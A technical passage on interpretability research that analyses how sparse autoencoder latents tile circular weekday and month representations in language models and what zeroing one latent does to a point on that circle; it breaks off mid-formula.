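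Doubling a point's radius doubles its L1 penalty under any set of latents, so 24 latents keep the same relative advantage over four, and the penalties above don't explain the result. The likely explanation is the encoder, which has to compute each coefficient with one weighted sum and one threshold. Suppose a latent points at Monday, on a ring centred on zero, and is active when the activation's component in that direction exceeds 0.8. At radius 1, it is active for Monday (component 1) but not for Tuesday (0.62). At radius 2, Tuesday's component is 1.25, so the latent is active for both. At radius 0.5, it isn't active even for Monday. A threshold that isolates a given arc at one radius therefore doesn't isolate the same arc at another.

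A cone doesn't have this problem. The shared part $w$ grows with intensity, so the encoder can use it as a threshold that rises with it. In the earlier example, Monday at intensity $\rho$ is $\rho(2, 1, 0)$ and Tuesday is $\rho(2, 0.62, 0.78)$. An encoder with weights $(-0.4, 1, 0)$ gives $0.2\rho$ for Monday and $-0.18\rho$ for Tuesday, so it picks out Monday at every intensity, with a coefficient proportional to $\rho$. The early stop that Michaud and colleagues found applies to rings that expand and contract around zero. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday ring grows along a separate axis, so a dictionary can divide it arbitrarily finely.

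The shared part also affects what the tiles contain. There are several ways to describe Monday at full intensity, $(2, 1, 0)$:

- A single latent pointing straight at it has a coefficient of $\sqrt5$, or 2.24.
- A general "weekday" latent along the axis needs a coefficient of 2, and a "Monday" latent in the plane of the ring adds another 1, for a total of 3.
- Three latents that stay on for all the days can span the whole cone, at a total of 2.83.

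The single latent has the lowest penalty under L1, and also when the penalty counts active latents. L1 training therefore favors a dictionary that has no general weekday latent and instead includes a copy of $w$ in every tile. In such a dictionary, zeroing a tile also removes its copy of $w$.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives names to the possible outcomes. Let $k$ be the number of dimensions that a feature manifold spans, which is 2 for a flat ring and 3 for a cone. A dictionary captures the manifold if there is a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

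$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

The same few latents then act as coordinates, and all of them are normally active together. The limit of $k$ is a little too strict when coefficients can't be negative, because a flat ring centred on zero needs three latents unless $b$ provides a suitable offset.

If a dictionary uses more latents than that, each one can specialise in a region. In shattering, the sets of latents that are on in different regions barely overlap, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several latents are on at every point, the set changes gradually with heavy overlap, and no group of $k$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. For the days of the week, shattering would give one latent per day, while dilution might give a latent for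 the weekend, another for Friday to Sunday, two near-duplicates for Monday and a dozen more, with several on for any given day.

The three outcomes also produce different firing patterns. Latents in a captured group fire together, those in a shattered group fire one at a time, and those in a diluted group show a mixture of both patterns.

To see when each outcome occurs, the researchers built artificial data with known structure. They made six variants of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices. They placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same typical size so that no shape would dominate the loss. Each of the two million training points was a sum of points from several manifolds plus a tiny amount of noise, and each test point combined points from four manifolds. They trained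 TopK dictionaries with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

The main score measures how well a small group of latents reconstructs one manifold's contribution. Latents are picked one at a time, each time choosing the decoder direction that explains the most of what remains, and the contribution is then rebuilt using only the dictionary's own coefficients for those latents. With very few active latents, the manifolds shattered. Capture was best at an intermediate number of active latents. Beyond that, it was diluted across many redundant latents firing at each point.

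The best number of active latents is less clear. The reconstruction score peaks at about 4, while the firing patterns separate the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16. The higher range fits the definition of capture better, because capturing four manifolds that each span two or three dimensions would require roughly ten latents to be active at once.

For real activations, nobody knows the right number of active latents in advance, and it probably differs from token to token. A dictionary trained with one setting could easily shatter some manifolds and dilute others.

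### What dictionaries do in Llama

The same team trained dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five designs: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The last two are variants of TopK. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and Matryoshka dictionaries arrange their latents in nested groups of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For the main analysis, the team kept only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The weekday test set had 420 sentences giving a time and a day. Other sets varied years, ages, temperatures and colours.

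None of this produced compact capture. As the researchers allowed more latents into the reconstruction of a manifold, the variance explained kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold spans, then levelled off. They conclude that current dictionaries are in the dilution regime. The curve alone doesn't establish that, since a shattered manifold would also need many latents. It is also an average over all manifolds and designs, so it doesn't show how poorly weekdays are captured or which design does best.

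The evidence for overlap comes from plotting each latent's coefficient against the value of the concept, like the tuning curves neuroscientists draw for nerve cells. For calendar years, the ten strongest latents in each dictionary had smooth bumps that covered limited, overlapping ranges. Most dictionaries also had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit, rising every ten years. The last-digit latents each cover several separate stretches of the manifold, so a tile is not always one continuous region.

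For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space in which the day representations vary most, ran each point through the dictionary, and coloured it by the latent with the largest coefficient. The maps show distinct regions for the different days, which confirms that latents favour particular days. But colouring by the largest coefficient always divides the space into distinct regions, even when several other latents are active at the same point. The maps therefore don't show whether the week is shattered, with few latents active at each point, or diluted across many.

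Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond to the names of months in Engels and colleagues' layer 8 dictionary for Mistral 7B. The 12 that contribute most account for only 28% of the group's total activation on those names. If the dictionary had given each month its own latent, that share would be close to 100%. Dalili and Mahdavi propose dictionaries built from blocks of several directions to avoid this splitting.

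Labels make each fragment look like a complete concept. Goodfire's summary of its Llama work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of two latents for the temperature manifold, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat. Both labels reasonably describe when their latents fire, but neither indicates that the two latents cover opposite ends of a single curve.

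Tiling is sometimes cleaner. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million tile the curve. Usually two are active at a time, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges. A reconstruction from these ten alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each latent. Dictionaries of other sizes had similar latents, although some of these split further by line width. Gurnee and colleagues selected the ten for their smooth profiles and large variation, so weaker latents may also respond to the count, but the close reconstruction suggests that they don't add much.

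In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same pattern in other ordered quantities, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found curves with orderly tiles when the model could read the quantity from the token itself. Quantities that required combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. A model can read the day from the token "Tuesday", so weekdays should be among the easier cases, but the answer to "two days from Sunday" may not be.

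### How the type of dictionary shapes the tiles

In the Llama maps, the regions have straight edges in L1 dictionaries and look like wedges in TopK dictionaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) explains why. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent turns on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, regardless of the other latents, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a ring of fixed size, such a boundary cuts off a single arc, whose width depends on the threshold. A latent aimed at Monday on a ring of radius 1 responds to Monday alone if the threshold is 0.8, to Sunday and Tuesday as well if it is 0.5, and to five days if it is −0.3.

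Whether a TopK latent activates depends on how its score compares with the others. If there are no offsets, multiplying the activation by a positive constant scales every score equally, so the same latents stay active. Each latent's region is then a set of directions, which forms a wedge. A TopK dictionary could therefore divide a ring centered at zero even if its radius varies. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries stopped at four latents on such a ring, but they didn't test TopK.

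Hindupur and colleagues tested the consequences with artificial clusters of points. When no flat boundary could separate a cluster from its neighbours, the best ReLU or JumpReLU latent scored at most 0.5 out of 1 for identifying it. They list weekdays among the concepts that may cause this difficulty. It shouldn't arise for single days on a ring of fixed size, because the seven days form a heptagon and a straight line can separate any corner from the rest.

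TopK had a different weakness, which was that it used the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK dictionary explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. A setting high enough for the most complex cluster gave the simplest one far more latents than it had dimensions, which is how dilution arises in the benchmark of 48 manifolds. In a language model, many concepts share the active latents on each token, so the effect on weekdays is harder to predict. But if the setting is 64, a token with little else to represent will still have 64 active latents, and some of the spare ones may well describe the day a second time.

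### Fragments or features in their own right

All of this assumes that the circle is the real feature and the latents are pieces of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view, that activations consist of one-dimensional features and a good enough dictionary finds them. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must have more latents or use at least twice as many at once. They also show that smaller dictionaries should find the most common features first, and larger ones should keep them.

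Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Endless subdivision of manifolds would make such matches less likely, because each larger dictionary would replace the old tiles with finer ones. Broad features that disappeared in larger dictionaries sometimes returned in still larger ones, alongside their narrower versions. If the same happened with weekdays, a large enough dictionary would have a general weekday latent as well as one for each day, despite the extra L1 penalty.

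To deal with circles, the researchers took all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected twelve latents related to months. They ignored the decoder directions and ran principal component analysis on only the twelve coefficients for each date. This gave much the same shape as the original vectors, so separate features are enough to produce the geometry. But if each latent fires most strongly in one month and weakly in the months on either side, the dates will form a ring in the coefficients whether the latents are twelve real features or twelve pieces of one circle. The researchers also chose the twelve latents by inspection, and their uniqueness proof requires every combination of features, up to the permitted number, to occur somewhere. That is plausible for a text that mentions several months, but much less so for a single token, which rarely represents two days of the week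 at once.

Prieto and colleagues' circle of months also supports this view, because it formed when a network compressed separate words, each recorded as present or absent. A dictionary with one latent per month would have recovered the network's original month inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that this explanation does not settle the dimensionality of the underlying features.

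The stability of the latents across training runs might help to show whether a dictionary is dividing a circle or recovering separate features, but the evidence is mixed. On a perfectly even circle, rotating all the tiles by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so different training runs should produce different tiles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports something close to this for Llama. Decoder directions match poorly between dictionaries, though the coefficients match well when only points on a particular manifold are compared. The persistent latents of Peng and colleagues and the character-count latents in Claude are evidence for stability instead. Weekdays are an awkward test case because they cluster at seven points, so a dictionary that divides a circle efficiently would put its latents in the same places as one that recovers seven separate features.

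## What zeroing one latent does to a point on the circle

Zeroing a latent can remove the weekday completely, turn Tuesday into a weak Monday, or leave Tuesday almost unchanged, depending on how the dictionary has divided the circle. The edit is always the subtraction $x' = x - z_i d_i$, so this formula explains much of the result.

### The radius after the edit

Start with a flat ring of radius 1 centred on zero, leaving out the part $w$ that all weekdays share. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between a point $x$ on the ring and the decoder direction $d_i$. Both vectors have length 1, so their inner product is $\cos\varphi$, and the squared radius after the edit is

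$$\lVert x - z_i d_i\rVert^2 = 1 - 2z_i\cos\varphi + z_i^2 .$$

The edited point is still on the circle only if this equals 1, which requires $z_i(z_i - 2\cos\varphi) = 0$. No more than two coefficients can satisfy this, because the subtraction moves the point along a straight line, which crosses a circle at most twice. If $z_i = 0$, the latent was already off and the edit does nothing. If $z_i = 2\cos\varphi$, the edit moves the point to its mirror image on the other side of the circle.

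The edit changes only the component along $d_i$. The perpendicular component stays at $\sin\varphi$, so zeroing an active latent turns the point away from $d_i$. The radius is smallest when $z_i = \cos\varphi$, because the edit then removes the whole component along $d_i$. The point reaches the centre only if it lies exactly along $d_i$ and $z_i = 1$.

### Tuesday in a four-latent dictionary

Suppose four latents point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, much like those in the smallest dictionary Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle. If Monday is at 0° and the other days follow at steps of 51.4°, Tuesday is 0.623 of the 0° latent plus 0.782 of the 90° latent.

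Zeroing the 90° latent for Tuesday leaves a point in Monday's direction with radius 0.623, which is a weak Monday. Zeroing the 0° latent instead leaves a point at 90° with radius 0.782, which looks more like Wednesday (12.9° away) than Tuesday (38.6° away). Both edits remove part of what made the day Tuesday, but what remains is still a weekday and resembles a neighbouring day.

The same latent has quite different effects on other days. This is what happens when the 90° latent goes to zero:

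| Day | Coefficient before | What remains | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | radius 1 at 0° | Monday |
| Tuesday | 0.782 | radius 0.623 at 0° | Monday |
| Wednesday | 0.975 | radius 0.223 at 180° | Thursday and Friday equally |
| Thursday | 0.434 | radius 0.901 at 180° | Thursday and Friday equally |
| Friday, Saturday, Sunday | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

This latent is strongest on Wednesday, so a researcher might well label it "Wednesday". Zeroing it on Wednesday removes most of the ring component, which would seem to support the label. But zeroing it on Tuesday produces Monday, which a researcher would not expect from the label. An average over all seven days would hide this difference because the edit does not change four of them.

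The result for Tuesday doesn't depend on the days being evenly spaced. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B. With Monday at 0° and any gaps in that range, a point at 90° is still closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday, though by less than a degree in the most extreme case.

Zeroing the 90° latent also moves Tuesday close to Monday's direction when the reconstruction is inexact. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers each of Tuesday's two coefficients by 0.05. If the edit keeps the reconstruction error, zeroing the 90° latent leaves 0.05 in that direction. The resulting point is (0.623, 0.05) instead of (0.623, 0), and it lies less than 5° from Monday's direction.

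### Finer tiles and bent loops

The number of latents matters more than either of those complications. With exact reconstruction and at most two neighbouring latents on, Tuesday comes apart as follows:

| Latents on the ring | Tuesday's two coefficients | After zeroing the larger | After zeroing the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.075 at 0°, 0.903 at 120° | 0.903 at 120° (Wednesday) | 1.075 at 0° (Monday) |
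| 4 | 0.782 at 90°, 0.623 at 0° | 0.623 at 0° (Monday) | 0.782 at 90° (Wednesday) |
| 8 | 0.882 at 45°, 0.158 at 90° | 0.158 at 90° (Wednesday) | 0.882 at 45° (Tuesday) |
| 24 | 0.576 at 45°, 0.433 at 60° | 0.433 at 60° (Tuesday) | 0.576 at 45° (Tuesday) |

The days in brackets are the nearest ones. The remainder lies along the neighbouring latent, so it can't be further from Tuesday than the spacing between latents. With 24 latents, that spacing is 15°, and either edit leaves a weaker Tuesday. Zeroing a latent is therefore more likely to produce the wrong day if the dictionary is coarse, and tends only to weaken the right day if it is fine.

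With three latents, zeroing the smaller coefficient leaves a point slightly outside the circle. The two active latents are 120° apart and partly oppose each other, so removing one moves the point outward. The mirror-image solution also appears here. A point at 60° has a coefficient of 1 on both the 0° and 120° latents, and zeroing the 0° latent moves it to 120° at exactly radius 1. When only two neighbouring latents are active, this can happen only if they are more than 90° apart.

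A loop that bends through extra dimensions is harder to push onto a neighbouring day. Suppose the days also go around a second circle, twice per week, with radius $r_2$ in a plane of its own. Zeroing the 90° latent of the four-latent dictionary leaves Tuesday's position in that second plane intact, whether other latents or the error term carry it. The inner products of the edited point with the two candidate days are

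$$\text{Monday: } 0.623 - 0.223\,r_2^2, \qquad \text{Tuesday: } 0.389 + r_2^2 .$$

Tuesday is the better match once $r_2$ exceeds 0.44. The Wednesday result, from zeroing the 0° latent, reverses at $r_2 = 0.35$. In the theory that Karkada and colleagues derived for months, the second wave has at least half the amplitude of the first. If weekdays are similar, both edits leave the damaged Tuesday closer to the original Tuesday than to any neighbour. A later layer that uses only the flat ring would still produce the wrong day, so the outcome depends on which dimensions the network uses.

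### Where the shared part goes

On the cone from the earlier example, Tuesday is (2, 0.62, 0.78), where the first coordinate is the shared part $w$. If the four ring latents carry only the ring, something else has to carry $w$, and zeroing the 90° latent gives (2, 0.62, 0). The edit leaves the shared "weekday" part at full strength and weakens only the information about which day it is. The result therefore differs from a Monday at 62% intensity, which would be (1.25, 0.62, 0) because the shared part would be scaled down too.

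Zeroing works much better if each day has its own latent and the latent's direction includes a copy of $w$. Setting Monday's latent to zero then takes (2, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0), the tip of the cone. The edit works at any intensity because the latent's coefficient scales with the whole vector. The argument for zero assumes this case, and L1 training favours it.

A dictionary with a general weekday latent and a separate tile for each day reconstructs the same activation, but zeroing the Monday tile gives (2, 0, 0), which represents a weekday but no particular one. Zeroing the general latent gives (0, 1, 0), which keeps what distinguishes Monday from the other days but lacks what all the days share.

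*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes this relationship formally, as a model of feature absorption. One dictionary has a general latent and a specific latent with perpendicular directions. Another keeps the general latent only for inputs where the specific feature is absent, and uses a merged latent where both are present. If the general coefficient is always $c$ times the specific one, which is $h$, the merged latent has

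$$d = \frac{c\,d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}}}{\sqrt{c^2+1}}, \qquad z = h\sqrt{c^2+1} .$$

For Monday, $c = 2$ and $h = 1$, so the coefficient is $\sqrt5$. The two dictionaries make the same contribution to the activation, so they score the same on any measure of reconstruction quality. But zeroing "the Monday latent" removes the whole weekday in one dictionary and only the day in the other.

A real dictionary can mix the two arrangements, with a general weekday latent that is on for some days and off for others. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in GPT-2 dictionaries across ten families of concepts, including weekdays and months. They picked the main latents for each family and counted how often all of them were off while some other latent carried a large part of the family's signal. In three standard designs with 120 active latents, this happened in 25% to 30% of the cases they scored.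 These figures are averages over the ten families, so the rate for weekdays alone could be different. In a dictionary with this mix, zeroing the general latent could remove "weekday" from Tuesday and have no effect on Monday.

Capture, in which a few latents span the whole manifold, gives the strangest result. Suppose three latents point at 0°, 120° and 240° around the ring, each tilted towards the axis, so that the 0° latent has direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). They work as coordinates, and all three are on for every day. Monday has a coefficient of 1.89 on the 0° latent and 0.47 on each of the others. Zeroing the 0° latent leaves (0.67, −0.33, 0), which is one third of (2, −1, 0), a faint weekday on the far side of the ring, midway between Thursday and Friday. Capture is the most convenient outcome for reading the manifold from a dictionary, but it makes the effect of zeroing a single latent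 hard to interpret.

### Redundant latents

In the simplest case of dilution, ten nearly parallel latents each supply a tenth of the vector for Monday. Zeroing one leaves 90% of the vector, pointing in almost the same direction. An experimenter who zeroes them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters, even though zeroing all ten would remove Monday completely.

Among the month latents that Dalili and Mahdavi found in Mistral 7B, the top 12 supply only 28% of the group's activation. As a rough estimate, even if each of those 12 belonged to a different month, and the months contributed equally, the best latent for a month would supply only about 28% of the group's activation on that month. Zeroing it would leave most of that activation in place.

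Researchers can get around redundancy by zeroing several latents together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected sets of latents linked to tasks that a model performs from examples or facts in its prompt. It zeroed each set at the last position of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. A small drop is hard to interpret because the set may be unimportant or just incomplete.

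Zeroing one of two nearly parallel latents can also do more harm than its share of the activation would suggest. Suppose two latents lie 30° on either side of Monday's direction, tilted out of the plane of the ring. With a coefficient of 0.577 each, they add up to Monday exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. Zeroing one leaves half of Monday plus 0.289 units in a direction unrelated to weekdays, where the original activation had no component.

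Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found strong evidence of this effect, though for a single direction rather than a circle. In the middle layers of many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at some tokens. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. One latent could represent this direction, but the TopK dictionaries they trained spread it over 38 to 106 latents that were only partly aligned with it, and each training run produced a different set.

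These latents made up about 1% of the dictionary but often dominated the rankings by zero-ablation damage. To find out why, Delisle and Tan took the 50 most damaging latents and removed only the part of each contribution that was perpendicular to the main direction, leaving the reconstruction along that direction intact. This still caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from zeroing the latents fully in the four models they tested. Most of the damage therefore came from perpendicular components that other latents had been cancelling, and very little came from losing what the latents jointly represented.

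Whether weekday latents cancel in this way is unknown, and the answer probably depends on the dictionary's design. A TopK dictionary isn't penalized for large coefficients, so its latents can cancel without penalty as long as it stays within its limit on active latents. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. That fits their explanation, since directions that partly cancel need larger coefficients to produce the same sum. If weekday latents do cancel, zeroing one could have a large effect that looks like proof of the latent's importance but comes from an unrelated disturbance.

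### Off the circle, out of range, or gone

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* states that when latents cover local patches of a curve, intervening on a single latent "pushes representations off the manifold". The paper offers this as an explanation for the poor record of steering with single latents, but doesn't measure it. Its steering experiments don't test it either, because they moved Llama's activations between the averages for neighbouring values and never along one latent's direction.

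On a flat ring, the radius formula supports the statement with only the two exceptions already given. On a cone, there is another important exception. A latent that points straight at a day moves the activation along that day's ray, which is part of the cone. "Off the manifold" also runs together three outcomes that can occur separately:

- The edited point may leave the fitted circle, the curve that a researcher draws through the average activation for each day. The radius formula settles this.
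- It may leave the range of natural activations, the vectors that the model produces on ordinary text. Only a comparison with real activations can settle this.
- It may lose the concept, so that later layers can no longer recover the day, or even the fact that the token is a weekday. This takes a test of the model's behaviour.

The cases for Monday, which starts at (2, 1, 0), show how loosely these go together:

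| Dictionary and edit | What remains | Position | Shared weekday part | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per day including $w$; zero it | (0, 0, 0) | tip of the cone | gone | gone |
| General latent plus tiles; zero the tile | (2, 0, 0) | inside the cone | intact | gone |
| General latent plus tiles; zero the general latent | (0, 1, 0) | outside the cone | gone | Monday's ring part intact |
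| Ten parallel latents including $w$; zero one | (1.8, 0.9, 0) | on the cone | 90% | Monday |
| Capture by three latents; zero the largest | (0.67, −0.33, 0) | on the cone | 33% | between Thursday and Friday |

The edit in the last row stays on the cone but moves Monday to the opposite side of the week, so an edit can stay on the manifold and still do harm. The activation for "banana" isn't on the weekday circle, so an edit that removes the weekday has to take the activation off the circle, and leaving it doesn't mean the edit failed.

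A point off the fitted circle may still be one that ordinary text produces, since Gupta and colleagues found that the radius shrinks when a sentence leaves the day ambiguous. Conversely, the three-latent edit on the flat ring that moved a point from 60° to 120° put it back on the fitted circle, but between Wednesday and Thursday, where activations from ordinary text may never fall.

Even at the tip of the cone, where the weekday part is what it would be for "banana", the rest of the activation still comes from the word "Monday" in a sentence such as "She called me on Monday". The rest may contain information about spelling, grammar and the preceding words that ordinary text always combines with a weekday, so the combination could be abnormal even if each part is normal on its own.

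### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have zeroed a single weekday or month latent in a language model and reported where the activation moved or how the output changed. This section derives the edited points from the geometry. They are correct for the dictionaries described, but we don't yet know which of those a real dictionary resembles.

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the closest test, using one of their block dictionaries, with eight directions per block, at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They chose the block that best detected weekday names and the block that best detected month names. Their prompts repeated a sentence up to the weekday or month name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first "Monday", they removed the part of the activation that lay in the block's eight dimensions. They then added up the model's probabilities for all seven weekday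 names as the next word, or all twelve month names in the month prompts.

| What they removed | Probability of a weekday name | Probability of a month name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| The selected block | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| The second-best block for the same concept | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| A random eight-dimensional space | 90.0% | 86.1% |

Subtracting a random vector as long as the removed component also made almost no difference, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the drop. But removing eight well-chosen dimensions took away only about half of the effect of mentioning a weekday. The baseline for this estimate is a related set of prompts in which an unrelated noun such as "lamp" replaced the weekday, and the model gave weekday names only 5.0%. The rest of the effect may lie in other directions at layer 8, or earlier layers may already have copied it to other tokens.

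If eight dimensions are not enough, a single latent from an ordinary dictionary is unlikely to do better, unless its direction happens to contain most of what the model uses. The experiment also can't detect the error that the four-latent example predicts, because a switch from "Monday" to "Tuesday" would leave the total probability of weekday names unchanged. A test of single latents would have to record each day's probability separately.

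*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) provides some evidence about tiles on a circular quantity from a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, including responses to moving stripes at various orientations. Ablating clusters of latents tuned to stripes at 0° substantially reduced accuracy at identifying that orientation but hardly affected accuracy for the others. This matches the geometry in one respect, since zeroing a tile should affect only the stretch of the circle where the tile is active. But the edit removed whole clusters rather than one latent, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the edited activations for 0° stripes represented a neighbouring orientation or no particular orientation.

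## How the network responds to activations off the circle

The position of an edited activation follows from geometry, but the later layers determine what the edit does to the output. The evidence about those layers comes from experiments that moved activations off the circle without zeroing a latent, for example by writing in a new position or following a straight line from one day to another. Their results narrow down what to expect from zeroing one.

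### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them two calendar arithmetic tasks. The 49 weekday prompts follow the pattern "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts combine twelve starting months with twelve durations. The model's answer is the day or month name with the highest logit, which is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

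| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |

Oddly, neither model can do the equivalent sums when the prompt states them as plain modular addition.

The intervention changes the starting day inside the model while the prompt stays the same:

1. Collect the activations at the weekday token in one layer for all the prompts, and keep their top five principal components.
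2. Fit a linear map from those five numbers to two, so that each activation lands as close as possible to its day's place on a circle of radius 1. Engels and colleagues call this map a circular probe.
3. Write the position of a different day onto the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

If $W$ contains the five principal directions, $P$ is the probe, $P^+$ is its pseudoinverse (which turns a position on the circle back into five numbers), $c$ is the new day's position and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

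$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\,(c - P W \bar{x}).$$

The edit uses only the new day's label, not an activation copied from a prompt about that day. Engels and colleagues made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model and measured how far the logits shifted from the original answer to the new one.

Engels and colleagues wrote a new position on the circle into the activation and averaged out the rest, because a model may hold the same information elsewhere in the activation and use it as a backup. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually had more effect than replacing the top five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. That comparison is relevant to zeroing a latent, which also leaves the rest unchanged.

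The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues could still change the answer about 70% of the time by editing the weekday token's activations up to layer 14, but not at all by layer 22. The layer 19 dictionaries that had weekday tiles in that model may be a poor place to test the tiles on calendar arithmetic, because the last token already has its own copy of the day by then.

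### What the radius does

To test how angle and radius affect the model's answer, Engels and colleagues also set activations to points that no weekday occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, and recorded the top answer at each point. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

If the network reads the day from the angle, an edit that only shrinks the radius may leave the answer unchanged. With 24 latents on the ring, zeroing either of the two latents active for Tuesday removes about half of the ring component but turns it by less than 10°, so the model should still treat the day as Tuesday. With four latents, zeroing the one at 90° turns Tuesday's ring component to Monday's direction. The model should then answer "Wednesday" instead of "Thursday" when asked for the day two days after Tuesday.

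A map of top answers doesn't show changes in the network's confidence, though. Suppose each day's logit is proportional to the length of the ring component in that day's direction. Halving the radius then halves every difference between logits. The ranking stays the same, but the odds between any two answers drop to their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 for Monday over Tuesday become 3 to 1.

The angle must also stop mattering near the centre, because at radius 0 all 100 angles are the same point. If the model favours certain answers whatever the prompt, that preference determines the answer once the ring component is short enough. In the example, a standing 4 to 1 preference for Tuesday outweighs odds of 3 to 1 against it, but not odds of 9 to 1. Llama 3 8B may well have such preferences. Of its 20 wrong answers on the weekday task, 11 were "Tuesday" (including as the day after Thursday)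 and 7 were "Thursday".

Mistral's existing mistakes also complicate tests of the geometry. Of its 18 wrong answers, 13 were exactly one day early, such as "Friday" for five days after Monday. A coarse dictionary should also make the model answer with a neighbouring day, so a test has to compare the edited model's mistakes with the unedited model's. Durations of one or two days would give the cleanest test, since Mistral got all 14 of those prompts right.

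The sweep has two further gaps. Every prompt mentions a weekday, so the average activation still contains the shared part $w$. Radius 0 is therefore the centre of the ring, and the sweep never reaches the tip of the cone. Averaging out the rest of the activation also removes anything that could contradict the new position, whereas when a latent goes to zero on "Tuesday", whatever else identifies the day as Tuesday remains.

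*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives some idea of how strong such competition can be. Its experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B at the last token by rotating the circles that represent ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and left the rest of the activation in place. To control the answers, the researchers set the radii to ten times their natural size. They suggest that these circles alone may not fully override the later computation. The weekday circle is a different case, but the result is a reason not to assume that the angle always determines the answer at a normal or reduced radius.

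The same paper also reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the starting day lies on a circle at its own token, but the model combines it with the duration at layer 18 by ordinary addition. A circular probe doesn't reliably find the answer on a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. These results qualify what the interventions by Engels and colleagues establish. Later layers do get the starting day from the circle, but they don't seem to reach the answer by rotating around it. This hardly matters for predicting the effect of zeroing a latent, because adding two to the wrong day still gives the wrong answer.

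### Straight lines across the circle

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edited the representation of the answer instead of the starting day. They used prompts such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and worked at the last token in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day of the week, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points.

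They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days, plus a single category for all other tokens. The outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because most of the probability that doesn't go to the answer goes to the days next to it. Distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, for all 42 ordered pairs of days, using 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next, but along a straight line through the interior, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. In the demonstration that accompanies Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that aren't days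 of the week.

To score how unnatural the outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance between two sets of probabilities,

$$D(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i},$$
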